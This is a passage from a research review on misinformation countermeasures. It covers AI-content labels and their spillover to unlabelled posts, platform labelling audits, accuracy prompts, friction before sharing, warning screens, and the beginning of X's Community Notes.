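*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, reports a similar effect from a larger project. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts, and labelling only some of the AI-made media made unlabelled content seem more authentic. A similar result with this many participants makes it less likely that the German finding was a fluke.

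For text, the evidence is less clear. Altay and Gilardi labelled only half of the AI-written headlines for one group and found no significant change in ratings of the unlabelled ones. In their second experiment, which labelled every AI-written headline, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The labels had lowered ratings by only 0.11 points. A spillover a third as large, the ratio from Pennycook and colleagues, would be about 0.04 points, so the result is consistent with both that ratio and no effect.

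Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, offer a reason why the effect might vanish in some studies. They measured whether people who had seen labelled AI images were more likely to think that later, unlabelled AI images were human-made. The total effect was close to zero. They suggest that the missing label made the later images seem more authentic, but the earlier labels made people more sceptical in general, and the two influences cancelled out. Separating influences like these usually requires assumptions that random assignment can't guarantee, so the near-zero total is the firmer finding. The explanation is still plausible, since general warnings about misinformation also make people doubt unlabelled items. If it is right, labels could make people either more or less likely to trust unlabelled items, depending on how alarming the labels are and how many of them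 people see.

### How much coverage is enough?

If labels make missed AI images more believable, a platform that misses most of them could increase the total belief in fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of where that point lies. Count the belief that one labelled image loses as 1 unit, so that each unlabelled image gains one fifth of a unit. If a platform labels 10 of 60 AI images, the labelled ones lose 10 units in total and the other 50 gain 10 units. Average belief in AI images doesn't change. In general, it falls only if

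*c* > (1 − *c*)/5, which means *c* > 1/6, or about 17%.

This threshold is imprecise. With the direct effect held fixed, the spillover's confidence interval gives a threshold between about 6% and 25%. Using only the gain for unlabelled AI images (0.011 points) gives 11%.

Fact-check labels seem to need more coverage. The same method gives a threshold of about 26% for Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, and about 32% for their second, based on the sharing figures for false headlines. They themselves estimate that warnings backfire overall if fewer than a third of false headlines carry them.

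In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how often platforms label AI content. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms over three weeks, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

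Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. The results also varied by tool. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

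On these figures, every platform except Instagram is above one sixth, and Instagram is too close to tell. But the audits probably overstate coverage of the images that matter most, those meant to deceive. Indicator used mainstream tools, many of which attach hidden data that platforms can read. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't add this data, or remove the data by taking a screenshot.

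AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, examined users' AI images in search results. It found labels on about half of those on TikTok and on 23% of only 13 posts on Instagram. TikTok users' own disclosures were often hard to spot among hashtags, so coverage in practice is lower than a count of labels suggests.

Coverage of false claims can be far lower. In September 2026, Indicator reported that crowdsourced fact-checks on Instagram had reached 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Delays lower coverage further. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to apply its tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. AI labels can avoid this delay, because a platform that reads an image's hidden data can label the image on upload.

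The break-even calculation does not show that a platform with 3% coverage is doing harm. Its weakest assumption is that the spillover stays the same at every level of coverage, and Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only one level, 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the spillover should shrink as coverage falls, because a missing label is then weaker evidence that an item is true. If readers judge coverage correctly, there is no break-even point, since even sparse labels lower their average belief in fakes. People who rarely see a label may also never think about what its absence means.

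The opposite could also happen, with people assuming that coverage is much higher than it is because a platform promised to label AI content and then labelled a seventh of it. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require an experiment that varies coverage and asks people what they think it is. Until then, the one-sixth figure is best treated as a warning that low coverage could backfire.

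The calculation also leaves out genuine photographs, for which the spillover is a gain. Suppose a feed contains 90 genuine photographs and 10 AI images, and the platform labels only one of the AI images, which is below the one-sixth threshold. If every unlabelled picture gains 0.019 points of belief and the labelled one loses 0.09, total belief in the AI images rises by about 0.08 points, while total belief in the genuine photographs rises by about 1.7 points, roughly twenty times as much. A platform might still decide against labelling so few if one convincing fake could start a riot or swing an election. But for ordinary pictures, labelling less than one sixth of the AI images would not make people's judgments worse overall.

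That gain depends on the photograph being used honestly. A genuine picture of one flood can illustrate a false story about another. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 claims, half of them false, each shown with a human-made or AI-made picture. People who saw AI labels on some posts were more likely than people who saw no labels to believe false claims with human-made photographs. The labels did not significantly change belief in true claims with such photographs.

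The researchers suggest two explanations. People may think the labels show that claims have been fact-checked, and so assume that unlabelled posts are true. Or the labels may draw attention to AI, leaving people less alert to older tricks such as photographs taken out of context. The second explanation fits the results slightly better, because the first, an implied truth effect, should have raised belief in the true claims as well.

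Labelling more AI images would not solve this problem. One of the two groups with labels saw a label on every AI image and on nothing else, so they could correctly infer that an unlabelled picture was human-made. Labels for authentic media might not solve it either. YouTube now shows "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos whose data confirms their origin. Such labels could remove the ambiguity about unlabelled media, much as "TRUE" stamps did for headlines, but a real video with a false caption would also qualify.

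## Do reminders to think about accuracy change what people share?

Accuracy reminders reduce the sharing of false content, but the effect is small and probably short-lived. In survey experiments, they cut people's intentions to share false headlines by about a tenth. Trials on Facebook and Twitter found reductions of 2.6% to 6.3% among users who had recently shared misinformation. The reminders don't require anyone to fact-check a post first, so they can work on the many falsehoods that never get a label. But they depend on people recognising a falsehood once they think about it.

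### The inattention account

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* that a headline's truth strongly affected whether people judged it accurate but had little effect on whether they would share it, even though most participants said it was important to share only accurate news. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) report that whether a headline suits someone's politics predicts sharing better than its truth does, while truth better predicts accuracy judgments.

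Their explanation, the inattention account, is that people share falsehoods they could recognise because they are not thinking about accuracy at the time. A feed mixes news with family photos and cat videos, and the count of likes under each post draws attention to what other people will think of it. Pennycook and Rand express the idea as a formula for how much a person expects to gain from sharing a post:

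*U* = −*a*₁*β*₁*F* + *a*₂*β*₂*C*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*β*ₖ*C*ₖ

*F* is how false the post is, and each *C* is some other quality, such as humour or political fit. Each *β* is how much the person cares about that quality. Each *a* is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality and 0 if not, and only a few can be 1 at once. The higher *U* is, the more likely the person is to share.

Suppose a false headline flatters someone's politics, which is worth 2 to them, and is funny, which is worth 1, but sharing a falsehood is worth −4. They can keep two of these qualities in mind. If they think about politics and humour, *U* is 3 and they probably share it. If a prompt makes them think about accuracy instead of humour, *U* is 2 − 4 = −2 and they probably don't, even though they care about the same things as before. For an otherwise identical true headline, *F* is 0, so thinking about accuracy subtracts nothing,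 *U* is 2, and they would probably still share it.

Some people may instead share falsehoods knowingly, to provoke others or cause chaos. Reminders about accuracy should have little effect on them, so experiments with reminders also test whether people share falsehoods through inattention.

### A typical experiment

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* used the most common kind of prompt. The test works like this:

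1. Researchers recruit people who use Facebook or Twitter and randomly divide them into two groups.
2. One group sees a single headline that has nothing to do with COVID-19 and answers the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" The survey presents this as a pretest and doesn't tell them whether they were right.
3. Both groups then see 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19, in random order, and rate how likely they would be to share each one.
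4. The researchers compare the two groups' discernment.

Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments of this general type, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10%, to 0.309 on a 0-to-1 scale. For true headlines, willingness was 0.396 without a prompt and 0.404 with one, a difference small enough to be chance. They estimate that prompts raised discernment, the gap in willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%, but that gap was only about 0.05 to begin with. Even after a prompt, people were about three quarters as willing to share a false headline as a true one.

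Several findings support the inattention account. Asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were had no effect on later sharing, so the question has to be about accuracy. People who had seen a prompt did not rate accuracy as more important afterwards, which suggests that the prompt changed their attention, not their values. Prompts also reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible. Across 15 experiments, the correlation between a headline's plausibility and the prompt's effect on it was 0.77. The account predicts this, but it also means that prompts do little to reduce the sharing of convincing falsehoods.

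All 20 experiments were Pennycook and Rand's own, so they could include every relevant study they had run between 2017 and 2020. Eleven of the 20 had never been published, and reviews of published work often miss studies that found no effect. They also analysed every experiment in the same way. But pooling can't correct for choices that one team makes repeatedly, such as which headlines to use. The gain in discernment also varied considerably between experiments, and was larger among Mechanical Turk participants than in more representative samples.

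Falsehoods are also much rarer in real feeds than in these experiments. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* tested a prompt at different proportions of misinformation and found that the prompt still worked when there was little misinformation. However, the prompt asked people to consider accuracy and told them that spreading misinformation is wrong, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

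### The replication dispute

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment with newer headlines that the original researchers had supplied. In the first stage, with 701 people, the prompt had no significant effect on discernment (*p* = .67, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three). Their two-stage plan then required more participants. With 1,583 people in total, the prompt raised discernment by 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale (*p* = .017), about half the original effect.

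Testing again after a second round of data raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction halves the usual significance threshold from .05 to .025. The main result passes, but an almost identical analysis, with *p* = .026, does not. A separate Bayesian test found only weak evidence that the prompt works. The data were 1.7 times as likely under the hypothesis that it works as under the hypothesis that it doesn't.

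The two studies also differ on which headlines the prompt affected. In the original, it made people more willing to share true headlines but didn't reduce sharing of false ones, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the replication, *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, it reduced willingness to share false headlines from 3.04 to 2.89 on a six-point scale and left true ones unchanged. The 20 pooled experiments match the replication on this point. However, their estimate of a single-headline prompt's effect on discernment is 0.034, more than twice the replication's estimate and above the top of its confidence interval (0.027). The replication is therefore better evidence that the original team's studies overestimate the effect than that there is no effect.

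Other tests have had mixed results. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a study in which prompts had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. It also describes a 16-country study in which prompts improved the quality of what people would share in some countries, but not in those where people believed more of the misinformation. The 16-country result is consistent with the inattention account, since someone who thinks about accuracy and still believes a falsehood has no reason not to share it.

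Prompts can improve what teenagers share, but they can also discourage them from sharing true information. In *Trust issues*, older adolescents who saw a prompt were less likely to share inaccurate websites and more likely to share accurate ones, although the prompt didn't change which sources they trusted. *Good news or bad news* tested a more pointed message telling high-school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. The message had a relatively large effect on misinformation, but it also slightly reduced students' willingness to share true information, much as general warnings reduce belief in true news.

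### Do prompts work on Republicans?

Researchers also disagreed about whether prompts work on Republicans. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) was an "adversarial collaboration", in which two teams on opposite sides of the question analysed the evidence together. They combined 21 studies, with 27,828 participants in total, and ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to define a Republican and whom to exclude. A result that appears in all 70 versions can't be due to one convenient choice.

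Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis. Whether they worked less well than among Democrats depended on the version, and half showed a significant difference between the parties. The single-headline prompt, which one team had regarded as a critical test, had a weaker effect among Republicans. It is therefore reasonably clear that prompts help Republicans share more accurately, but it is unclear whether they help Republicans less than Democrats.

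### The Facebook and Twitter trials

Pennycook and Rand describe an early test on a live platform, with Twitter users who had shared articles from Breitbart and Infowars, two partisan sites that publish misleading stories. Automated accounts followed these users and sent a private message to those who followed back, asking whether a neutral headline was accurate. The researchers randomly chose the day on which each person got the message. Over the next 24 hours, people shared links to more trustworthy news sources.

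*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* tested a method that a platform could use more easily. In early 2023, a team at Meta randomly divided 33,043,471 American Facebook users into two groups. One group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy prompts over three weeks in place of ordinary ads. The prompts included critical thinking tips and a nine-second video that encouraged people to "check for accuracy". Facebook counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or its own software had flagged it.

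Only 6.5% of the users had shared any misinformation in the week before the trial. In the hour after their first prompt, about 2.13% of these recent sharers shared misinformation, compared with about 2.19% of similar users who saw an ordinary ad. That is a relative reduction of 2.6%, or roughly 6 fewer people in every 10,000. The prompts had no significant effect on anyone else, or on the number of other posts people shared.

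The Twitter trial, run by academics between October 2021 and April 2022, showed more prompts to fewer people. All 75,763 users had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, tweets about a "deep state", or hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest in Ottawa. The treatment group was meant to see about three prompts a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 video ads. That group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. But only about 60% of the treatment group saw any of the ads, and the researchers estimate that those who did shared 6.3% less low-quality content.

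The measures were rough. For most of the Twitter users, "low quality" described a whole website, so an accurate article from a poor site was counted as low quality. For the Canadians, the researchers counted protest hashtags, which can appear in tweets that make no false claim. Prompts had no significant effect on the fraction of users' tweets that was low quality.

The figure of 75,763 also leaves out a fourth experiment, with 81,290 Twitter users who had not recently shared low-quality content. Prompts did not significantly affect them, and when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the reduction was under 1% and not significant. They argue that a prompt can only reduce sharing among people who would otherwise have shared something. The Facebook trial supports this, as it also found an effect only among recent sharers. Even so, a platform that showed prompts to everyone should expect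 an average effect smaller than 3.7%.

### Why the effects are smaller than in surveys

One reason is that many people in the platform trials never noticed a prompt. Another is that the trials misclassified some posts, whereas survey researchers know which headlines are false. If prompts reduce the sharing of real misinformation by 9%, but a third of the posts counted as misinformation are accurate and unaffected, the measured reduction is 6%. Prompts can also affect the control group, because when someone who saw a prompt decides not to share a post, friends in the control group may never see it. This makes the two groups look more alike.

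But some of the gap may reflect a weaker effect, because people may predict their own behavior badly or see more convincing falsehoods online than in surveys. In their 2025 paper on field studies, Roozenbeek and colleagues list several conditions that must all hold for a prompt to change what someone shares. The person must be inclined to share misinformation by mistake, be open to influence, and pay attention to the message. They must then come across a falsehood they would otherwise have shared before the effect wears off. Few people will meet every condition at any one time, so even a prompt that works well in a survey may barely change average behavior on a platform.

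### Does a reduction of 2.6% matter?

About 2.1 million people in the Facebook trial had recently shared misinformation. If all of them had seen a prompt, about 1,200 fewer would have shared misinformation in the following hour. That reduction is small, but it is similar in size to the effects of other online advertising, and an ad costs little to show.

The total effect could be larger because each share exposes more people to the post. Suppose each share of a false post leads to *r* further shares on average, where *r* is less than 1. One initial share then produces 1/(1 − *r*) shares in all, or 10 if *r* is 0.9. If prompts make everyone 2.6% less likely to share, including the first person, the expected total falls to about 7.9, a reduction of 21%. If *r* is 0.5, the reduction is only 5%, so prompts would help most against posts that spread widely.

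This calculation assumes that everyone who sees the post is still affected by a prompt, which would require far more prompts than either trial used. Neither trial measured these knock-on effects, so they are a reason to run larger trials but not yet a benefit to count on.

### How long does a reminder last?

The effect lasts at least a few minutes within a survey. In eight of Pennycook and Rand's experiments, it was somewhat larger for the first four headlines than for later ones, but the overall decline was not statistically significant. But *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that the replication found some evidence that the effect wore off after several headlines.

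On Facebook, the prompts had no detectable effect over the full three weeks. That is to be expected if a prompt works for only about an hour. Someone who uses Facebook for an hour a day would spend 21 hours there during the trial, including about three hours soon after a prompt. If sharing is spread evenly over that time, a 2.6% reduction in those three hours lowers the total by only about 0.4%, which is too little to detect because sharing varies so much.

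The early Twitter experiment found an improvement over 24 hours, but it could not record when people read the message or reliably detect longer effects. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that results can depend on the time window, so the one-hour result on Facebook would be more convincing if another trial repeated it with the same window.

Frequent prompts may keep the effect from fading, since it did not weaken during the Twitter campaign. However, people might learn to ignore prompts they see every day for months. The 50 videos on Twitter were meant to prevent this, but the longest campaign lasted only 22 days. Platforms could also put the reminder where people can't scroll past it, such as in a pop-up before they share, though this also adds friction.

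### Identity, habit and rewards

Other researchers think inattention explains only a small part of why people share misinformation. Roozenbeek and colleagues point to research suggesting that most people who share it do so for partisan reasons, and few by accident. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* found that people more strongly favour news that suits their own side when they hold extreme views or see the issue as a moral one. On this account, people share stories to support their group, and accuracy is secondary.

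In Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments, prompts improved discernment more for false headlines that suited a person's politics than for those that favoured the other side. We would expect the opposite if the explanation above were complete. Pennycook and Rand suggest this is because people already share more of what suits their politics, so there is more sharing for a prompt to reduce. In their model, identity is still one of the things people care about when they share. But we can learn little from survey averages about the few users who share most of the misinformation, who may be the most partisan.

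An intervention designed around identity also tended to work less well on conservatives, so this pattern is not specific to accuracy prompts. *The Misleading count* tested a display of how many people had judged a post misleading. The display reduced sharing intentions, but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, it generally worked better on Democrats and Labour voters than on Republicans and Conservatives. This may be partly because right-leaning participants were already less willing to share the posts, so there was less to reduce.

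People may also share whatever earns a reaction, until it becomes a habit. In *Tokenization of social media engagements increases the sharing of false (and other) news*, people were about 9 percentage points more likely to share misinformation when they earned tokens for the engagement their posts received. Possible penalties for sharing misinformation cut the increase to about 4 points. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* reports six experiments with 951 people. When social rewards and punishments depended on whether a post was true, people shared considerably more true information relative to false.

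These findings point to changing the feedback a platform gives, so that people see how much others trust a post and not just how many like it. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, contrast this approach with measures aimed at users, including accuracy reminders. People would see such feedback every time they post, so it wouldn't depend on their remembering a message. But the evidence on tokens and truth-based rewards comes from experiments, and their effects may shrink on a real platform, as those of accuracy prompts did.

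## Does an extra step before sharing help?

An extra step helps most when it makes people judge whether a post is true. In several survey experiments, people who had to explain or certify a headline's truth before sharing it became more selective about what they shared. Steps that only slow people down tend to reduce the sharing of true and false posts alike. Most of the figures platforms have published can show only that people shared less overall.

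Friction can change sharing by adding effort, giving people time to think, or making them judge the post. A second click mainly adds effort, and people put off by it are as likely to drop a true post as a false one. Time and judgment can improve discernment but, like accuracy prompts, only for falsehoods that people can recognise. Most real steps combine these effects. For example, writing an explanation requires judgment but also takes time and effort.

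### Explaining and judging

In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, Fazio (2020) asked 501 Americans how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 6. About half the participants first had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false. This group rated their willingness to share false headlines at 1.79 on average, compared with 2.11 in the control group, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. For true headlines, the two groups hardly differed (2.20 and 2.17).

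Participants had already seen half of the headlines earlier in the experiment. Asking for an explanation reduced their willingness to share these familiar falsehoods by 0.22 points, compared with 0.42 for new ones. Repetition makes claims seem truer, so participants may have had fewer doubts about the familiar headlines. This is a problem for platforms because people repeatedly see the falsehoods that spread most.

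Fazio suggests that explaining may have made people consult what they already knew, slowed them down, or reminded them that accuracy matters. No group simply waited before answering, so the experiment can't show whether a pause alone would have worked.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, came closer to separating the effect of judgment from that of effort. They randomly assigned 1,668 people to one of four groups. One group said whether they would share each headline. Another first judged whether it was accurate, a third also wrote a reason, and a fourth also picked reasons from a checklist. The table combines the reductions they report at each stage, so each row compares a group with the one that faced no extra step.

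| Steps before sharing | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | False shares per true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | −18% | −37% | −23% |
| Judge accuracy, write a reason | −29% | −54% | −35% |
| Judge accuracy, write a reason, use the checklist | −42% | −62% | −34% |

The checklist reduced sharing of true and false headlines by similar proportions, so the mix of shared headlines didn't change. The other two steps increased the proportion of shared headlines that were true, but people also shared fewer true headlines, which Fazio had not found. Most studies measure the effect by subtracting sharing of false headlines from sharing of true ones, and none of the three steps significantly changed that difference.

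Asking people to write a reason also seems to have reduced sharing partly because it took effort or gave them second thoughts. People rarely wanted to share headlines they had just judged false (6% without a written reason and 5% with one). The drop in sharing came from headlines they had judged accurate, some of which were true.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that small improvements multiply as a post passes from person to person. If three people in a row had to judge a post's accuracy and responded as in the experiment, about 25% as many false posts would get through all three (0.63³), and 55% as many true ones (0.82³). The mix would improve a great deal, but nearly half of the true posts that would otherwise have travelled that far would be lost.

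An accuracy prompt, which adds no step before each share, tends to have a smaller effect. For *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) recruited 7,498 Kenyans and 7,794 Nigerians through Facebook ads and surveyed them through a Messenger chatbot. After an accuracy prompt about one unrelated post, participants were 2.3 percentage points less willing to share false COVID-19 posts, a 4.9% relative reduction. Their willingness to share true posts did not change significantly.

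The study also asked people to write why they would or wouldn't share one unrelated story, a task closer to Fazio's. In the first stage, an algorithm gradually assigned more participants to whichever of 40 combinations of treatments seemed most promising, and the writing task did not reach the second stage. But Offer-Westort and colleagues warn that they can't say whether the treatments they dropped were better or worse than doing nothing.

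### Certifying that a post is true

A stricter step lets people share only posts they declare to be true. *Self-certification* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated social network where participants tried to gain followers. Every share earned about 100 followers, whether the post was true or false.

In the first experiment, 149 Americans saw 20 posts about the war in Ukraine. Judging each post's accuracy before deciding whether to share it raised discernment by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When people could share only the posts they had called true, discernment rose by 17 points. Much of the difference arose because people who only judged accuracy still shared some posts they had just called false, which the restriction prevented.

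Some people knowingly share falsehoods, and not always to deceive. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined why participants would share headlines they thought were false. The most common reasons were that the story was entertaining or that it would be amusing to see who believed it. Others wanted to check the claim, start a debate or warn friends about it. A certification rule would block all of these shares unless the platform let people mark a post as false when they shared it.

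The second experiment was a harder test because Howe and colleagues chose political posts that people especially wanted to share. They showed the posts to 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats.

| Condition | Change in discernment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Certification | +7 |
| Fact-checks on every post | +4 (not significant) |
| Certification and fact-checks | +29 |

Fact-checks and certification address different problems. Fact-checks cut the share of false posts that people believed from almost 40% to about 20%, but people still shared false posts when they didn't have to certify them as true. With certification alone, people could still honestly certify the false posts they believed. These fact-checks covered every post and were always right, which no platform could match.

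People could also have lied about a post so they could share it. Howe and colleagues found no evidence of this, because certification did not significantly raise the share of false posts that people called true. But that result combines people with and without fact-checks. Among people without fact-checks, those who had to certify called about 8 percentage points more of the false posts true. That difference is twice its standard error, which puts it on the edge of statistical significance. Some of these people may have lied or talked themselves into believing what they wanted to share. The temptation would be greater on a real platform with real followers.

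A third experiment, with 434 people, replaced expert fact-checks with the judgment of earlier participants. People who tried to share a false post were told that most of those participants thought it was false, and could continue only if they certified it. Discernment rose by 23 points. True posts needed no certification, but only because the majority had been right about every post.

A plain confirmation click has less support. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures in a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, including confirmation clicks, fact-checks and a message raising awareness of misinformation. The message worked best. It reduced the sharing of false news and increased the sharing of true news, an increase that added effort alone could not produce.

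### What platforms have tried

Twitter ran the best-documented trial of adding friction to every share. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, it began prompting people who pressed "retweet" to add a comment, which turned the retweet into a "quote tweet". They could leave the comment blank. The company hoped the prompt would make people think about what they were sharing.

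According to The Independent's *Twitter made it harder to share misinformation*, Twitter reported 23% fewer retweets, 26% more quote tweets and 20% less sharing overall. These figures are consistent only if quote tweets had been about 6% of all shares, so the increase replaced very few of the lost retweets. The new comments also showed little sign of thought. Android Central's *Twitter gives up on its quote tweet experiment, restores retweet feature* reports that nearly half were a single word of agreement and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter restored the ordinary retweet in December 2020, according to an update to its *2020 election update* (2020).

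Outside researchers confirmed the fall in sharing. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that people shared them significantly less after the change, with a larger fall for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. A step that treats every post alike can therefore change the political mix of what people see, because some users respond to it more than others.

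Twitter also showed a warning to people who tried to share tweets it had labelled as disputed or misleading. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reports that the company credited this prompt with a 29% fall in quote tweets of labelled tweets. *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, found that Donald Trump's tweets with a label and an extra screen spread further and for longer than his unlabelled ones. This doesn't show that the warning backfired, since Twitter may have labelled the tweets that were going to spread most anyway. The 29% figure is also weak evidence that the prompt worked, because it is the company's own before-and-after comparison.

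Other companies have also published figures. TikTok said that its pop-up and banner on unverified videos reduced sharing of them by 24%. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and it reported 70% fewer such messages. Meta has reported under the EU's code of practice on disinformation that about a quarter to two fifths of people who start to reshare a fact-checked post give up when a notice appears, depending on the service and the period. Twitter tested a prompt that asked people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, and said that 33% more people then opened articles first.

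| Step | Which posts it affects | What the company's figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's prompt to read first | Articles the user hasn't opened | More reading |
| Twitter's prompt to quote | All retweets | Less sharing |
| WhatsApp's forwarding limit | Messages already forwarded many times | Less sharing |
| Twitter's warning before sharing | Labelled tweets | Less sharing of disputed posts |
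| TikTok's pop-up | Unverified videos | Less sharing of doubtful videos |
| Meta's notice | Fact-checked posts | Abandoned shares of mostly false posts |

Only the last three relate to falsehood, because someone had already picked out the posts. WhatsApp can't read the encrypted messages it limits, so its rule applies equally to true and false warnings about a flood. The limit may still help if falsehoods are more common among heavily forwarded messages than among the rest, but a count of forwards can't show whether they are. People who open an article before sharing it may also still share a false one.

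Meta's figure lacks a comparison, although it seems the most direct. People also abandon shares without seeing a notice, because they change their minds or pressed the button by mistake. If 35% give up after a notice and 10% would have given up without one, the notice stops only 25 of every 100 attempts. Meta could measure the notice's effect by withholding it from a small random group.

### Full-screen warnings and side notices

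Interruption also affects what people read. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, borrowed two designs from Google's security warnings. One was a short notice beside a search result. The other filled the screen after a click and stayed until the user went back or chose to continue.

In a laboratory study, 40 students searched for facts such as the party of Taiwan's premier. Half saw side notices and half saw full-screen warnings. Each student got two warnings, and could always find the answer on another site. The side-notice group clicked through to the flagged site in 33 of 40 cases, and the full-screen group in 18 of 40. Thirteen of the 20 students in the side-notice group didn't realise they had seen a warning about disinformation. Everyone in the full-screen group noticed the warning, but seven thought it was about a virus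 or some other harm and hurried back without reading it.

A second study tested eight full-screen warnings on 238 online workers. The workers visited an alternative source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of searches without one. Some warnings explained what disinformation is, while the bluntest said only that the website was dangerous.

The explanation made no detectable difference. Among liberals, 87% visited another source after seeing the design they understood best and 85% after seeing the one they understood worst. Among conservatives, the figures were 76% and 83%. Designs that made people fear harm did no better than those that didn't. Kaiser and colleagues therefore suspect that the interruption itself changed behavior. Several students had said that going back was easier than dealing with the warning.

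That is a reasonable guess, but the second study did not test it. Some of the groups were small (only 25 warnings among conservatives for the design they understood best), so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from information. Kaiser and colleagues also acknowledge that the vague warnings may have worked through fear and the clear ones through understanding, with similar results. The laboratory study provides some evidence that information helps. Students who understood the warning visited another site in 21 of 38 cases, compared with 13 of 42 for the rest. But most of those who understood it had seen the full-screen version, so this comparison can't separate the effect of understanding from that of interruption.

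Participants could also comply very easily, because another search result a click away answered the same question and they had no attachment to the flagged site. Someone who wants to read a particular article, or to share a post because it supports their side, has no such substitute.

### Lost shares, annoyance and clicking through

The main drawback of friction is that people also share less true information. Suppose people try to share 1,000 posts, of which 50 are false. If they had to judge the accuracy of each post first, with the effects that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found, the step would stop about 18 false shares and 171 true ones, or more than nine true shares for every false one. Now suppose the platform instead shows a notice only when someone tries to share a post that fact-checkers have rated false. If 10 of the 50 false posts have that rating and the notice stops a quarter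 of those shares, it would prevent two or three false shares and no true ones, unless the fact-checkers had made a mistake.

A platform therefore has to choose between a step that reaches every falsehood but has large drawbacks and a milder one that misses most of them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest asking about only some shares as a compromise. This reduces the drawbacks and the benefit together, so it makes friction easier to tolerate without increasing the benefit relative to the drawbacks.

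Annoyance is harder to measure. Five of the 40 students in Kaiser's laboratory study mentioned inconvenience or said they might tire of the warnings, and one would probably turn them off if they appeared often. Seven said they distrusted such warnings because earlier ones had been wrong or too restrictive.

Many people share anyway, even the first time they see a prompt. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) reports on participants who had chosen to share disinformation and were then shown a prompt. Of those shown the kind of prompt already in use, 78% still shared it. Prompts designed to calm emotions did somewhat better, with 66% sharing after a distraction and 70% after a request to consider another perspective. Since everyone had already decided to share, the rate could only fall, and some might have changed their minds without a prompt.

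## Do labels still work on real platforms and after repeated exposure?

A misleading post on X gets about half as many reposts after the platform attaches a user-written correction as it otherwise would. But the correction usually arrives after most of the sharing is over, so the post's total reposts fall by only about 10 to 15%. Researchers know less about whether people stop responding to a notice they see repeatedly. The best evidence on that comes from computer security and medicine.

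The main test of labels on a real platform is Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections. It began as a small pilot in January 2021, and notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study the system. A note explains what is wrong with the post, often with a source, so its effect may differ from that of a bare "false" tag.

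### How a note reaches the public

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, which at first only other contributors can see. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X doesn't simply average these ratings, because one political camp could then push through any note it liked. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the model, which predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

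predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

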